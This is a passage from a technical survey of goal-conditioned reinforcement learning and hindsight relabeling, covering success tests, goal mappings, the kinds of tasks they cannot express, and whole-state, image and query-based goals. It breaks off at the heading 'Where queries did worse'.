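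The pen task has a similar ambiguity. The 2018 report gives a position tolerance of 5 cm, while the current documentation gives 1 cm (this may be an error in the documentation). The environment picks each target position by adding a random offset of at most 4 to 6 cm, depending on the axis, to the pen's starting position. A pen that never moved would meet the position requirement for about half of all targets with a 5 cm tolerance, but for only about one in 180 with a 1 cm tolerance.

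Requiring a target position as well as a target rotation seems to make the block task far harder. When OpenAI announced the tasks, it reported that DDPG with HER had learned a successful policy for RotateXYZ, which requires only the rotation. Melnik and colleagues kept the 2018 training settings and trained on RotateXYZ for 300 rounds, or 57 million steps. They trained on the Full block task, which requires both, for 2,000 rounds, or 380 million steps. At 25 steps per second, that is 26 days of simulated practice for RotateXYZ and 176 days for Full.

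The choice of axis may matter too. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning for in-hand robotic manipulation using Davenport chained rotations* (2022) splits block rotation into separate tasks for the x, y and z axes. It allots 4 million steps each to x and y, and 2 million to z.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation using Simulated Locomotion Demonstrations*, Kilinc, Hu and Montana (2019) also ran both the Rotate and Full variants. Their method first trains the object to move to its target as if it had its own motor, then rewards the hand for reproducing that motion. For the Full variants, they trained one guide for position and another for rotation. A single guide for both tended to favour one, for example by rotating the object before moving it, and generally led to worse results.

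These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the goal definition. Researchers choose the training budget, so it measures difficulty only indirectly. The object's shape also matters, since Melnik and colleagues gave the Full egg task half as much training as the Full block task, with the same tolerances. The algorithm's settings matter too, and *Solving Challenging Dexterous Manipulation Tasks With Trajectory Optimisation and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that HER did significantly better on the Full block task when the probability of a random action was cut from 0.3 to 0. The paper's own method, which plans motions with the help of the simulator, reached close to 100% on that task and substantially outperformed HER even after that change. The Full task is evidently achievable, but much harder for HER than rotation alone.

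An average over "the hand tasks" can therefore combine results from tasks with quite different requirements. *Diversity-based Trajectory and Goal Selection with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2021), for example, uses rotation alone as the goal for the block and the pen, but both rotation and position for the egg.

### Is the success test to blame, or relabeling?

One objection is that the designer wrote f before any relabeling, so an agent trained on the same f without relabeling would be just as indifferent to an upside-down box. This is true of the standard robot tasks, and relabeling does not appear in premise 4.

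Ordinary reinforcement learning needs only a reward for the current goal, and that reward can come from any source. Suppose a factory has a moulded tray with a switch that closes only when a box sits in it the right way up. If the switch triggers the reward, the agent is rewarded for correct orientation even though nobody has written a test for it. If a person inspected each delivery and accepted or rejected it, the reward could also depend on whether the box is cracked.

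Relabeling cannot use such a signal by itself. When the box ends up 13 cm from the tray, there is no switch at that spot to detect whether the box would have fitted in a tray there. The algorithm needs a reward for a goal that nobody commanded, so the designer has to write a formula for what the switch would have registered if the tray had been there. If the formula uses only the box's position, it loses the information about orientation that the switch provided.

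Asking a person instead would be impractical at the scale of the 2017 experiments. Training ran for 200 epochs of 50 cycles, with 16 episodes of 50 steps in each cycle, for a total of at least 160,000 episodes and 8 million transitions. With k = 4, the relabeled copies need another 32 million rewards.

If a designer kept the switch for commanded goals and used the formula only for the copies, an upside-down box in the tray would get −1 from the switch but 0 from the formula when the hindsight goal is in the same place. If originals and copies covered the same states and goals equally often, the average reward for an upside-down delivery would be 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.2, which is much closer to the 0 for a correct delivery than to the −1 for a miss. The imbalance would be worse early in training, because the originals then contain hardly any deliveries to the commanded place.

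Relabeling requires a computable f and spreads the gaps in that formula through most of the data, though it doesn't create them. However, an agent rewarded only by the switch might never close it. HER avoids that problem but requires the designer to define success in code.

### Could a richer mapping fix this?

If m leaves out the box's rotation, the designer can add it. With m(s) = (position, rotation) and a test that checks both, an upside-down box and an upright one are different outcomes, and hindsight goals include position and rotation. This works for any feature in the simulated state, as long as the feature is in the output of m, the test and the policy's inputs. The Rotate variants of the hand tasks show that including a feature in the output of m is not enough, since the pen's position is in that output but has no effect on success.

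Every requirement added to m shrinks the goal sets, and the extra training for the Full block task suggests how much this can slow learning. Users must also specify an orientation whenever they command a position, even if the orientation doesn't matter to them. At the extreme, m returns the whole state, and the agent has to match *nuisance variables*, the parts of the state that don't matter to the user's task. Vélez García and colleagues found that this hurts performance badly in manipulation tasks.

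Some requirements are the same for every goal, and these are easier to put in the test than in the mapping. A designer who wants the puck to be at rest could leave m as it is and change the test to

f_g(s) = [|g − s_object| ≤ 7 cm and speed ≤ 5 cm/s].

This breaks the 2017 condition on m. A puck moving at 1 m/s satisfies no goal, not even its own position, so f_{m(s)}(s) = 0. The consequences are mild, because the relabeled transition gets a reward of −1, and a program could skip such states when it chooses hindsight goals. In the Farama Foundation interface, the program could pass the speed to the reward function through `info`.

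The tolerance could also become part of the goal. OpenAI's list of research ideas for HER includes giving value functions the success threshold as an input, and perhaps also replacing the threshold in hindsight. A user could then ask for a box to be placed within 1 cm of its target one time and within 7 cm another.

All of these remedies require the designer to think of the feature in advance. Someone who notices that boxes arrive upside down can add rotation to the goal, but the success rate won't show the problem.

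### Has the reward engineering only moved?

Andrychowicz and colleagues say that HER avoids "the need for complicated reward engineering". Kilinc and colleagues say that sparse rewards in general apply to many tasks without hand-engineering.

This is well supported as a claim about reward shaping. The three Fetch tasks needed almost no reward beyond one formula with one tolerance and no weights to balance. The shaped rewards tested in 2017 did badly even though the team tried several remedies, including rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and rewarding the gripper for moving toward the object. Kilinc and colleagues likewise found that HER did worse with distance rewards than with sparse ones.

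The designer still has to make many decisions by hand, and the tolerance is an important one. The 2017 tolerance of 7 cm is larger than the box, so a box could pass while lying entirely to one side of the target point. For the puck, the tolerance was 20 cm, and targets were drawn from a square 60 cm wide. A circle of that radius covers 35% of the square, so a policy that always stopped the puck in the middle, regardless of the target, would succeed 35% of the time.

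Harder tasks require more design decisions. Kilinc and colleagues built a task in which the arm must bend a chain of hinged blocks into a given shape. They defined the goal as the position of every block, set the tolerance at 2 cm and drew the targets from a short list of shapes. In their stacking tasks, every block must be within 5 cm of its place in the tower. This test depends only on the positions of the blocks, so a tower passes even if the gripper is still holding the top one. To make learning easier, they started each episode with the first block already in position and put the targets flat on the table in half of the training episodes.

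In MagBotSim, a simulator that includes object-pushing tasks, a single switch determines whether the agent must match the object's orientation as well as its position. By default, a position counts as reached within 5 cm. When orientation matters, the object must instead cover at least 90% of the target shape. The simulator also gives a reward of 1 for an object at the goal, with penalties of 0.01 for each step and 10 for a collision. Designers evidently still add weighted terms for other things they care about, even when they use a sparse measure of success.

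HER removes the work of deciding how much each kind of partial progress is worth, but the designer still has to define success. Reward shaping requires that definition too, and Andrychowicz and colleagues needed a success condition to score the results of their distance rewards. HER adds the requirements that a program can compute success for goals nobody commanded (f) and can identify a goal that each state achieves (m).

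## Which tasks the assumption leaves out

It is not obvious how many tasks the success test and the mapping rule out. A world of three bits is small enough to count them. It has 8 states, from 000 to 111. For the purposes of the test, a goal is simply its goal set. Eight states have 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty subsets, so there are 255 different goals that at least one state satisfies. The common ways of defining goals cover few of them:

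- *Whole-state goals* give 8, one for each state.
- *A fixed mapping to the first two bits* gives 4. The goal "10", for example, has the goal set 100 and 101.
- *Matching any chosen bits* gives 26. A goal can require each bit to be 0, require it to be 1 or ignore it, which makes 27 combinations, and the one that ignores every bit doesn't count. Vélez García and colleagues define goals this way, with the coordinates of a robot's state in place of bits.

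The 26 goals include all those from the first two schemes. They leave out "not 000" because seven states satisfy it, and every goal in the three schemes has one, two or four states. They also leave out "an even number of ones". Four states satisfy it (000, 011, 101 and 110), but a four-state goal in the third scheme has to fix one bit, and each bit takes both values among these four states. With ten bits, matching any chosen bits gives 59,048 of the roughly 10³⁰⁸ possible goals.

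Andrychowicz and colleagues' assumption excludes none of the 255 sets. A designer could put all of them in the goal space, and the mapping m could return any of the 128 that contain a given state. But to specify an arbitrary set, a user has to give a yes or no for every state, which takes 8 digits here and about a trillion in the bit-flipping game with 40 bits. Any practical goal space therefore omits nearly all possible sets, which matters only if users want some of the omitted ones.

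The losses come from two separate choices, what m discards and how the test compares the rest with the goal. If m returns the first two bits but the test can be any function of them, there are 15 possible goals instead of 4, including "not 00". If m returns all three bits and the test can be any function of them, all 255 goals are possible. Below, the *usual projection* means a mapping that copies a few numbers out of the state, together with a test of their distance from a target. The *formal assumption* means only the weaker 2017 condition, which allows any yes-or-no test on a single state.

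*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that set their own goals. It defines a goal as a compact representation that the agent receives as input, paired with an achievement function that measures progress. The achievement function can return any number, so it is more general than a success test. The survey sorts goals into four types: a choice from a list of objectives, target features of a state, a yes-or-no problem, and a balance between several objectives. The 2017 robot tasks use target features as goals, as do 20 of the 27 methods the survey classifies. Colas and colleagues think the four types cover only a small fraction of the goals people pursue.

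### Goals that one state can settle

Matthews and colleagues give "wash up the dishes" as an example of an abstract goal. Countless arrangements of clean plates in the rack satisfy it, but the usual projection would copy the plates' coordinates and so specify only one. The formal assumption allows any arrangement, because a test can check whether every plate is clean. With ten plates, m could return the number of clean ones, and the goal k could mean "at least k clean plates". An episode that ends with three clean plates then counts as a success at washing three. This approach requires someone to write code that recognises a clean plate, and a simulator that represents dirt.

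The usual projection also can't describe either-or goals, such as "find a red object or a wooden one", an example from Colas and colleagues. It describes a single region around a target, but this goal set is the union of two separate regions. A designer can instead let the goal list two targets and have the test accept either, which doubles the length of the goal input. To relabel an episode, the program puts the achieved position in one slot and a random position in the other.

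An agent trained on single targets can sometimes handle an either-or goal with no extra training. If the environment is deterministic and episodes end at the first success, the shortest route to either target is the shorter of the two separate routes, so the agent can compare its two Q-values and follow the higher one. Comparing Q-values doesn't work when the goal requires both targets. In the three-bit world, the state 000 is one flip away from "the first bit is on" and already satisfies "an even number of ones", but satisfying both takes two flips. Colas and colleagues describe work by Tasse and colleagues that treats goals as a Boolean algebra, so that an agent can combine known goals with "and", "or" and "not" straight away. They add that this approach seems limited to goals that are target features.

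Relations between objects also fall outside the usual projection. "The red block is next to the blue one" can be true anywhere on the table, so no single pair of target positions captures it. In the three-bit example, "the first two bits are equal" is not among the 26 goals either. If m subtracts one block's position from the other's, being next to each other becomes an ordinary target. Covering every pair this way takes more subtractions as the number of objects grows, and ten objects have 45 pairs. "Sort objects by size", another example in the survey, depends on many pairs at once, and "put the cylinder in the drawer" needs code that detects containment.

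Negation is equally easy to define, but relabeling helps less with it. Suppose the goal is "the block is anywhere except at g". In the current pushing task, a target covers at most about 9% of the square, so about 91% or more of positions satisfy this goal. A hindsight goal of this form is nearly as uninformative as "any state". The agent already gets plenty of successes but lacks examples of failure. A designer who wants to train on negated goals should therefore sometimes relabel with a goal that the episode *violated*, whereas m provides goals that it achieved.

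### Goals that depend on the whole episode

"Avoid the wet floor" usually means avoiding it all the way to some destination. Suppose the short route to a target takes 10 steps and crosses the wet patch, while the dry route takes 14. Under the 2017 reward, the agent receives −1 for each step before arrival, whether the floor is wet or dry, so it learns to cross the patch. Narrowing the goal set doesn't help, because the robot's position at the target is the same on both routes.

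The standard remedy is to add memory to the state. One extra bit records whether the robot has touched the wet floor, and the test accepts only states where the robot is at the target and the bit is off. The formal assumption holds again, but the state space is twice as large. The policy must also receive the bit, because otherwise the agent couldn't tell whether it can still succeed.

Relabeling becomes harder if the user can also choose which area to avoid. It relies on the commanded goal not affecting what actions do, and the memory bit breaks this condition because whether the robot has entered the forbidden area depends on which area the goal forbids. When a program swaps in a new area, it has to recompute the bit from the start of the episode, so it can't relabel a transition using only the robot's positions before and after it.

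*Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (2025) deals with this by labeling whole recorded trajectories. For each one, the algorithm draws several boxes with random centres and random widths up to a set maximum. It labels the trajectory a success at avoidance if none of its states lies in any box, and a failure otherwise. It then adds the boxes and the label to the input for training. This requires no mapping from trajectories to avoided areas, because the agent will often have avoided a small random box. The maximum width needs some care, because very large boxes would make nearly every trajectory a failure.

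Tasks that require keeping something true over time are a borderline case. *A tale of two goals* (2025) contrasts goals that an agent only has to reach with pole-balancing, where the pole must stay upright until the episode ends. As with the puck that stops on its target, the 2017 reward encourages this to some extent, and if the agent can keep the pole up without fail, doing so is optimal. But the reward measures the average time outside the goal set, and a user may care about the chance of a perfect episode. Suppose that episodes last 50 steps, and ignore discounting. Policy A lets the pole dip for one step in every episode, so it averages 1 step outside the goal set. Policy B is perfect in nine episodes out of ten but drops the pole at the start of the tenth, so it averages 5. A therefore earns a higher average reward, even though it never balances the pole for a whole episode.

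A counter of consecutive upright steps fixes this. The goal becomes "reach a count of 50", and B now scores better. The counter also works well with relabeling, because an episode in which the pole stayed up for 20 steps counts as a success for the goal "reach a count of 20". The drawback is that the state and the goal each need one more number.

Other goals depend on order or on distant events. Colas and colleagues mention "jump twice" and "Open the yellow door after you open a purple door". They report that every approach in their survey uses goals whose completion can be judged from any single state. Designers can work around this limit by adding features of the history to the state, such as the difference between the current state and the initial one. Colas and colleagues call such representations ad hoc and suggest giving the reward function a memory, for instance with a recurrent neural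 network.

The size of the memory depends on the task. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use the example of a robot that must reach several points in a given order without entering an unsafe area. With k points, the memory needs k + 1 values to record how many the robot has reached, and one more bit to record whether it has entered the unsafe area. If the robot may visit the points in any order, the memory must record which of the 2ᵏ possible sets of points it has visited. A *reward machine*, a finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task, is a common way to organise this memory. People can write one by hand or translate it from a temporal logic formula, but Gómez Ruiz and colleagues warn that translation typically produces large machines that are hard to interpret.

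A large memory doesn't always prevent relabeling. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) describe a man who set out to park in every space of a particular supermarket's car park. If there are 200 spaces, the memory is a list of 200 yes-or-no entries recording which ones he has used. The mapping can return this list, so someone who has parked in three spaces has achieved the goal of parking in those three. The test for whether a goal has been achieved is also easy to write. It is uncertain whether a network would generalise across the 2²⁰⁰ possible lists.

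### Manner and side effects

Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games for a simulated child's bedroom and collected 98 of them. In one game, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. Broken objects are visible in the final state if the simulator can represent breakage. Stepping off the rug and back leaves no trace, so the state needs an extra bit to record it. Goals that depend on force or effort have the same problem, because the success test takes only a state and can't distinguish two actions that lead to the same state unless the state also records which one the agent took.

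Each of these additions is easy, but a designer can't foresee all of them. Davidson and colleagues translated the games into short programs that run on a record of the player's states and actions, and counted 126 different structures in them. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half appeared only once, including two in the block-throwing rule. The participants were inventing games, so their goals may be more elaborate than the errands people would give a robot. Still, the result suggests that a fixed list of features would cover the most common requirements and miss many rare ones.

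Some instructions ask for no side effects in general, as in "wash the dishes and leave everything else as it was". To check this, the test compares the current state with a stored copy of the initial state. The designer still has to decide what counts as "everything else", for example whether it includes a sink left full of soapy water.

Memory doesn't help with a related instruction, "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call such tasks *modal* because they concern what the agent could do, not only what it does. In the ordinary three-bit world, the agent can return to 000 from anywhere, so all eight states satisfy the instruction. If the third bit could be switched on but never off, only the four states with that bit off would satisfy it, even though the eight states are the same.

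Skalse and Abate prove that, for any modal reward and any given dynamics, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies in the same order. But no single ordinary reward function does so for all dynamics, unless the modal reward is vacuous, meaning that it doesn't really depend on the dynamics. A designer who knows the environment completely could therefore list the states from which return is possible and use the list as a goal set. Skalse and Abate object that this is laborious and defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unknown environments. They also note that much research on avoiding side effects is naturally expressed in modal terms.

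### Limits that apply to any reward function

Some of these exclusions are not specific to relabeling. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examine which tasks a *Markov* reward function can express, meaning one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They consider three ways to define a task in a finite environment:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all have the same value from the start state, and a higher value than every other policy;
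- a partial ordering of policies from better to worse;
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.

Their Theorem 4.1 states that, for each of the three types, some environment has a task of that type that no Markov reward function realises. The theorem assumes that policies and rewards are deterministic and that the discount factor is part of the environment.

The simplest nontrivial example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one of the states. For instance, a robot makes two trips and should use the left corridor for one and the right corridor for the other, in either order. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for going left and right on the first trip, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards on the second. Both acceptable plans must earn the same total, so L₁ + R₂ = R₁ + L₂ = M. The forbidden plans, "left twice" and "right twice", earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁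 + R₂, which add up to 2M. At least one of them therefore earns at least as much as the acceptable plans.

The 2017 reward depends only on the next state, so it is a special case of a Markov reward and cannot express any task that Markov rewards cannot. Markov rewards in general can express more. For example, one could subtract 100 for each step on the wet floor, which solves the earlier problem without memory.

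The theorem shows only that inexpressible tasks exist, and how much this matters depends on what counts as a task. Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and found that some of the sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried. A larger share of sets was inexpressible when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. But Skalse and Abate note that if a task is just one desired policy, which always picks the same action in a given state, then some Markov reward makes that policy optimal, such as a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take. They prefer the stricter requirement that the reward rank all policies correctly, because training on hard problems rarely finds the best policy.

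The limits also assume that the reward must use the environment's original states, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes explicit in discussing these results. As with the wet floor, the solution is to add memory. If the state records which corridor the robot took first, the robot can be rewarded for taking the other one on its second trip.

No single richer language removes every limit. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying what an agent should do. Reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express tasks the other cannot. Some of the others are more general than both, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of those is practical to optimise in general.

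### Speed against energy

The 2017 reward favours speed but does not account for energy. Suppose one route takes 10 seconds and 50 joules, and another takes 14 seconds and 20 joules. If the user values each second saved at 5 joules, the combined totals are equivalent to 100 joules for the fast route and 90 for the slow one, so the slow route is better. At 10 joules per second, the totals are 150 and 160, so the fast route is better.

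A goal set can't represent this preference, because both routes reach the target and the user just likes one more. For such cases, Colas and colleagues let the goal be a set of weights on several objectives, and they note that the reward is then neither a distance nor a yes-or-no classifier. The formal assumption fails completely here, because no state "achieves" an exchange rate of 5 joules per second, so m has nothing to return. Relabeling can still work if the relabeler chooses among reward functions instead of achieved goals, an approach covered in a later section.

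A fixed energy budget is easier to handle. The designer adds an energy meter to the state and makes the budget part of the goal. An episode that reaches some spot after using 12 joules then counts as a success at "reach this spot with at most 12 joules". A limit on *average* energy use, rather than on each episode, is harder to express. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward ranks policies in the same order as a multi-objective task, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. "Be as fast as possible while keeping average energy use under a limit" is not a weighted sum, so no single Markov reward can express it except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already respects the limit.

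### Goals without a usable test, and worlds that never repeat

People can often judge an attempt at a task that they couldn't define in code. Subramani and colleagues cite a simulated agent that learned to do backflips from a reward model, a network that learns to score behaviour. A backflip may well have a precise definition, in which case the formal assumption doesn't exclude it. But someone still has to write the test, and the test needs more than a single state, since an agent that is upside down in mid-air may be doing a backflip or just falling. A learned test can replace a hand-written one, but it requires human judgements, and the network makes errors.

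Another problem arises when the environment generates a new world for each episode. Matthews and colleagues argue that target states are then meaningless as goals, because the agent never sees the same observation twice. This is right for complete observations. A program can still relabel an episode with its own final state, but no user will ever command that goal in a later world. Conditions that recur across worlds avoid this problem. For example, standing next to a furnace, one of the Craftax goals, means the same thing on any map. But someone has to write the list of these conditions.

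The other exclusions are also harder to fix by hand when the environment changes. For example, a list of the states from which the agent can return is valid for only one map. In a related result, Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible by a reward function in each of several environments with the same states and actions, even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

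### The verdicts

In this table, "formal assumption" means that the task fails even the weak requirement that goal achievement can be checked with a yes-or-no test on a single state, with no memory added.

| Kind of task | Example | What excludes it | How to restore it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract goal | Wash up the dishes | Usual projection | Add a feature such as the number of clean plates | Code to detect the feature |
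| Negation | Block anywhere but here | Usual projection | Add negated goals to the goal space | Successes are uninformative, so the agent needs examples of failure |
| Avoidance on the way | Reach the target without touching the wet floor | Formal assumption | Add a memory bit | Recomputing the bit if the forbidden area can change |
| Either-or | Find a red object or a wooden one | Usual projection | Let the goal list alternatives | Longer goals |
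| Relation | Red block next to the blue one | Usual projection | Add relative positions | Number of pairs grows quickly |
| Keeping something true | Pole upright for the whole episode | Formal assumption, if any lapse counts as failure | Add a counter to the state and the goal | One extra number in each |
| Order or history | Yellow door after a purple door | Formal assumption | Add memory of past events | Memory can grow exponentially |
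| Manner | Throw the block without leaving the rug | Formal assumption, unless the final state shows it | Record the relevant behaviour | Many rare requirements to foresee |
| No side effects | Leave everything else as it was | Formal assumption | Store the initial state | Deciding which changes matter |
| Keeping options open | Always be able to return to the start | Nothing in a known environment; no single test works for all dynamics | List the suitable states for each environment | Full knowledge of the dynamics |
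| Trade-off | Speed against energy | Formal assumption | Use a budget for each run, or reward functions as goals | A budget is only a limit; with reward functions, m has no role |
| Recognisable only by a person | A backflip | No one can write the test | Learn the test from human judgements | Labels and errors |
| Worlds generated afresh | Any target state from an earlier world | Whole-state goals | Use features that recur | A hand-written list of conditions |

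## Using the whole state as the goal

A designer who doesn't want to decide which features a goal covers can make the goal cover all of them. The mapping m is then the identity, as in the bit-flipping game, and the success test is [s = g]. Every recorded state can serve as a hindsight goal for the steps before it. Relabeling doesn't need a tolerance, because a recorded state equals itself exactly.

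This choice is common in *offline* goal-conditioned learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for this setting with 8 types of environment and 85 datasets, uses the whole state as the goal space because this makes training "fully unsupervised". The agent learns, without labels, to get from any recorded state to any other in as few steps as possible. *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes that the goal space equals the state space, and *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two could differ but mostly treats them as equal. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows goals to cover "all or a subset of the state dimensions", so the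 designer still has to choose which.

OGBench gives the agent a complete state as its goal, but someone still had to choose which features of that state determine success when each task is tested. When a robot arm must move a cube, for example, only the cube's position counts. Standard training doesn't use this choice, but the benchmark also has variants whose goals contain only the features that the success criterion uses, such as the agent's x and y coordinates in a maze.

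Using the whole state as the goal makes training harder for the agent. In the one-cube task, the state has 28 numbers, three of which give the cube's position. The other 25 describe the arm's joints, the gripper and the cube's rotation. Suppose a hindsight goal comes from a moment when the gripper was 20 cm above the cube and moving left. An agent that puts the cube in the right place and stops misses this goal. It must also raise the gripper and move it left at the recorded speed. Because the gripper is moving in the goal state, the agent can pass through that state but can't stay in it.

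### Goals given as images

With camera images, the designer has no list of coordinates to choose from, so the whole image is the natural goal. However, the success test [s = g] is useless because two photographs of the same scene almost never match in every pixel. Counting the pixels that differ doesn't work well either. If a puck is 10 pixels wide, moving it 10 pixels to the side changes as many pixels as moving it 40, so the count doesn't show which position is nearer.

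Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, replaced both the mapping and the test with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a *latent code*, and a decoder, which redraws the image from the code. Training also makes the codes roughly follow a bell curve, so a program can draw a random code that stands for a plausible image. Their method works as follows:

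1. Collect images with a random policy (10,000 for most tasks) and train the VAE on them.
2. Draw a random code as the commanded goal and run the policy.
3. Relabel the transitions. About half of the training goals are codes of images from later in the same episode, and the other half are random codes.
4. Set the reward to −‖e(s′) − e(g)‖, the negative distance between the code of the next image and the code of the goal.

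The encoder e acts as the mapping m, and a distance replaces the yes-or-no test. A random goal is useful here even if the agent never came near it, because the distance still shows which steps brought the agent closer. In a simulated pushing task, the equal mixture of the two kinds of goal did best by a large margin.

On a real robot arm, the method left a puck 4.5 cm from its target on average over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for HER. Nair and colleagues had to give HER a pixel-difference reward, so this comparison mainly shows that the latent distance is better than the pixel distance. Images also have the advantage over state vectors of staying the same size however many objects are on the table. A policy trained with two pucks worked when there were two, one or none.

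The user still can't specify which parts of the goal image matter. The image shows the arm as well as the puck, and the simulated tests of 2018 counted the arm's distance from its position in the image as part of the error. The VAE learns to reconstruct all the pixels, whether or not they matter to the task, so a large arm may influence the code more than a small puck. Drawing random codes as goals also assumes, according to *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019), that the agent can reach every state in the data at any time. If the recordings include a blue mug and the table now holds only a red box, the agent may practise for a goal that it can't achieve.

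### Doing without a distance

Nair and colleagues had to choose the latent distance, and tried several before settling on the plain Euclidean one. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward without a distance. The reward for a goal is proportional to the probability of being in exactly that state at the next step (a probability density, if states are continuous). The Q-value is then the probability of being there at a random future time, with nearer times more likely.

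The agent never has to compute this reward. One network encodes a state and action, another encodes a possible future state, and their inner product is a score f(s, a, g). Training raises the score when g really did come later in the same episode and lowers it when g is a random state from the data. The best possible score is

f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)],

where p(g | s, a) is the chance of finding g in the future after taking action a in state s, and p(g) is the chance of finding it after a random step. If lifting the gripper leads to g 10% of the time and a random step does so 1% of the time, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. The policy picks the actions with the highest scores. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as showing that hindsight relabeling is a reinforcement-learning algorithm by itself, not just an addition to one.

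The formula also shows which nuisance variables are harmful. Suppose the state consists of a cube c and a flickering lamp n that the agent cannot affect. Then p(c, n | s, a) = p(c | s, a) p(n) and p(c, n) = p(c) p(n), so p(n) cancels and the lamp has no effect on the score. The arm's pose would not cancel, because it depends on the agent's actions. With a perfectly trained network, the agent would therefore ignore the lamp but still try to match the arm's pose in the goal.

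In all but one of the experiments, goals had as many dimensions as states. The exception was a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 111 dimensions, for which Eysenbach and colleagues used only the x and y position as the goal. The method doesn't need a distance measure, but they still tested it partly with a hand-picked projection.

### Better encodings of the same goal

Later work has mostly tried to encode whole-state goals better. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) lists methods that learn encodings from the time between states, from contrastive training like that of 2022, and from value functions. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) describe a goal by how many steps the agent needs to reach it from every other state. They prove that this description contains enough information for an optimal policy and leaves out *exogenous noise*, meaning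 differences between observations of the same underlying situation. For a robot seen through a camera, they count the arm's pose as part of the underlying situation, so the description, like the contrastive score, leaves out the lamp but still includes the arm.

In practice, they learn an approximation from recordings. They tested it with GCIVL, an algorithm that learns a goal-conditioned value function from recordings and then imitates the actions that turned out better than expected. The average success rate on 13 OGBench tasks rose from 34% to 41%. It rose from 52% to 89% with one cube and from 35% to 60% with two, but fell from 47% to 31% in a task where a four-legged robot dribbles a ball. On two puzzles with image goals, it fell from 22% and 65% to zero, probably because the network had to process the goal image separately from the current one. The gains with cubes suggest that part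 of the problem with whole-state goals is how the network receives them, since the goal sets didn't change.

In mazes, though, the encoding of the goal seems to matter little. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, computed the exact distances that the 2025 method approximates. GCIVL averaged 48% over five maze tasks with the exact distances and 51% with the learned ones. Adding enough noise to roughly reverse the order of distant goals lowered success by only about 5 to 6 points in a large maze. A richer encoding of the agent's *own* position helped far more, raising GCIVL's success in that maze from 32% to 84%, but someone has to identify which numbers in the observation are the position. The experiments cover only navigation, so they don't contradict the gains with cubes.

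### Marking the coordinates that count

Vélez García and colleagues change the goal set instead of the encoding. They pair each goal state g with a *query* q, a string of zeros and ones with one digit for each number in the state. A 1 means that the number counts, and a 0 makes it a nuisance variable for this goal. The goal set contains every state that matches g wherever q is 1. For continuous states, the success test is

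f_{g,q}(s′) = [(1/n) Σ qᵢ(s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε_q],

where n is the number of ones in q and ε_q is the tolerance. To relabel a transition, the algorithm picks a state from the data, usually a later one in the same episode, and draws a query at random. The 2017 condition on m holds whichever query the algorithm draws, because a state always matches itself. A query of all ones gives whole-state goals, and keeping the same query throughout gives an ordinary projection.

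The network receives the query, the current state and the goal state, with learned placeholders in the positions that don't count. The policy also receives the complete current state, because it needs the joint angles to move the arm whatever the goal is. After training, a user can change what counts as success by changing the query.

The experiments compare four ways of relabeling the same recordings:

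- *Whole state*: every number counts.
- *Task projection*: only the numbers in the benchmark's success criterion count, and this is fixed before training.
- *Blockwise queries*: 15% of queries mark every number, 15% mark a random selection, and 70% mark one to four runs of neighbouring numbers.
- *Semantic queries*: each query marks groups that a person has defined, such as the cube's position or the gripper's state.

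Each was combined with five learning algorithms, including GCIVL. GCBC imitates the actions that led to a goal in the recordings, CRL is the contrastive method from 2022, and GCIQL is a relative of GCIVL that also learns a Q-function. The fifth, GCDL, estimates the number of steps remaining. Vélez García and colleagues introduced it as a diagnostic tool because its estimates are easy to interpret.

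Five of the eight OGBench tasks involve a robot arm. Two have one cube and two have two cubes, with cleaner or noisier recordings, while the fifth adds a drawer, a window and two buttons. The other three are mazes, two for a moving point and one for a four-legged robot. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the five algorithms:

| Tasks | Whole state | Blockwise queries | Semantic queries | Task projection |
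|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (5 tasks) | 24.5 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Point in a maze (2 tasks) | 47.2 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 47.6 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (1 task) | 55.4 | 49.8 | 68.0 | 80.0 |

The point mazes serve as a control. The state there is just the position, so there are no nuisance variables to remove, and the choice of goals makes almost no difference. For the robot arm, queries recover most of the advantage of the task projection without anyone choosing the projection in advance. On average, semantic queries did no better there than blockwise ones, so labeling the groups by hand brought no benefit.

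### Where queries did worse

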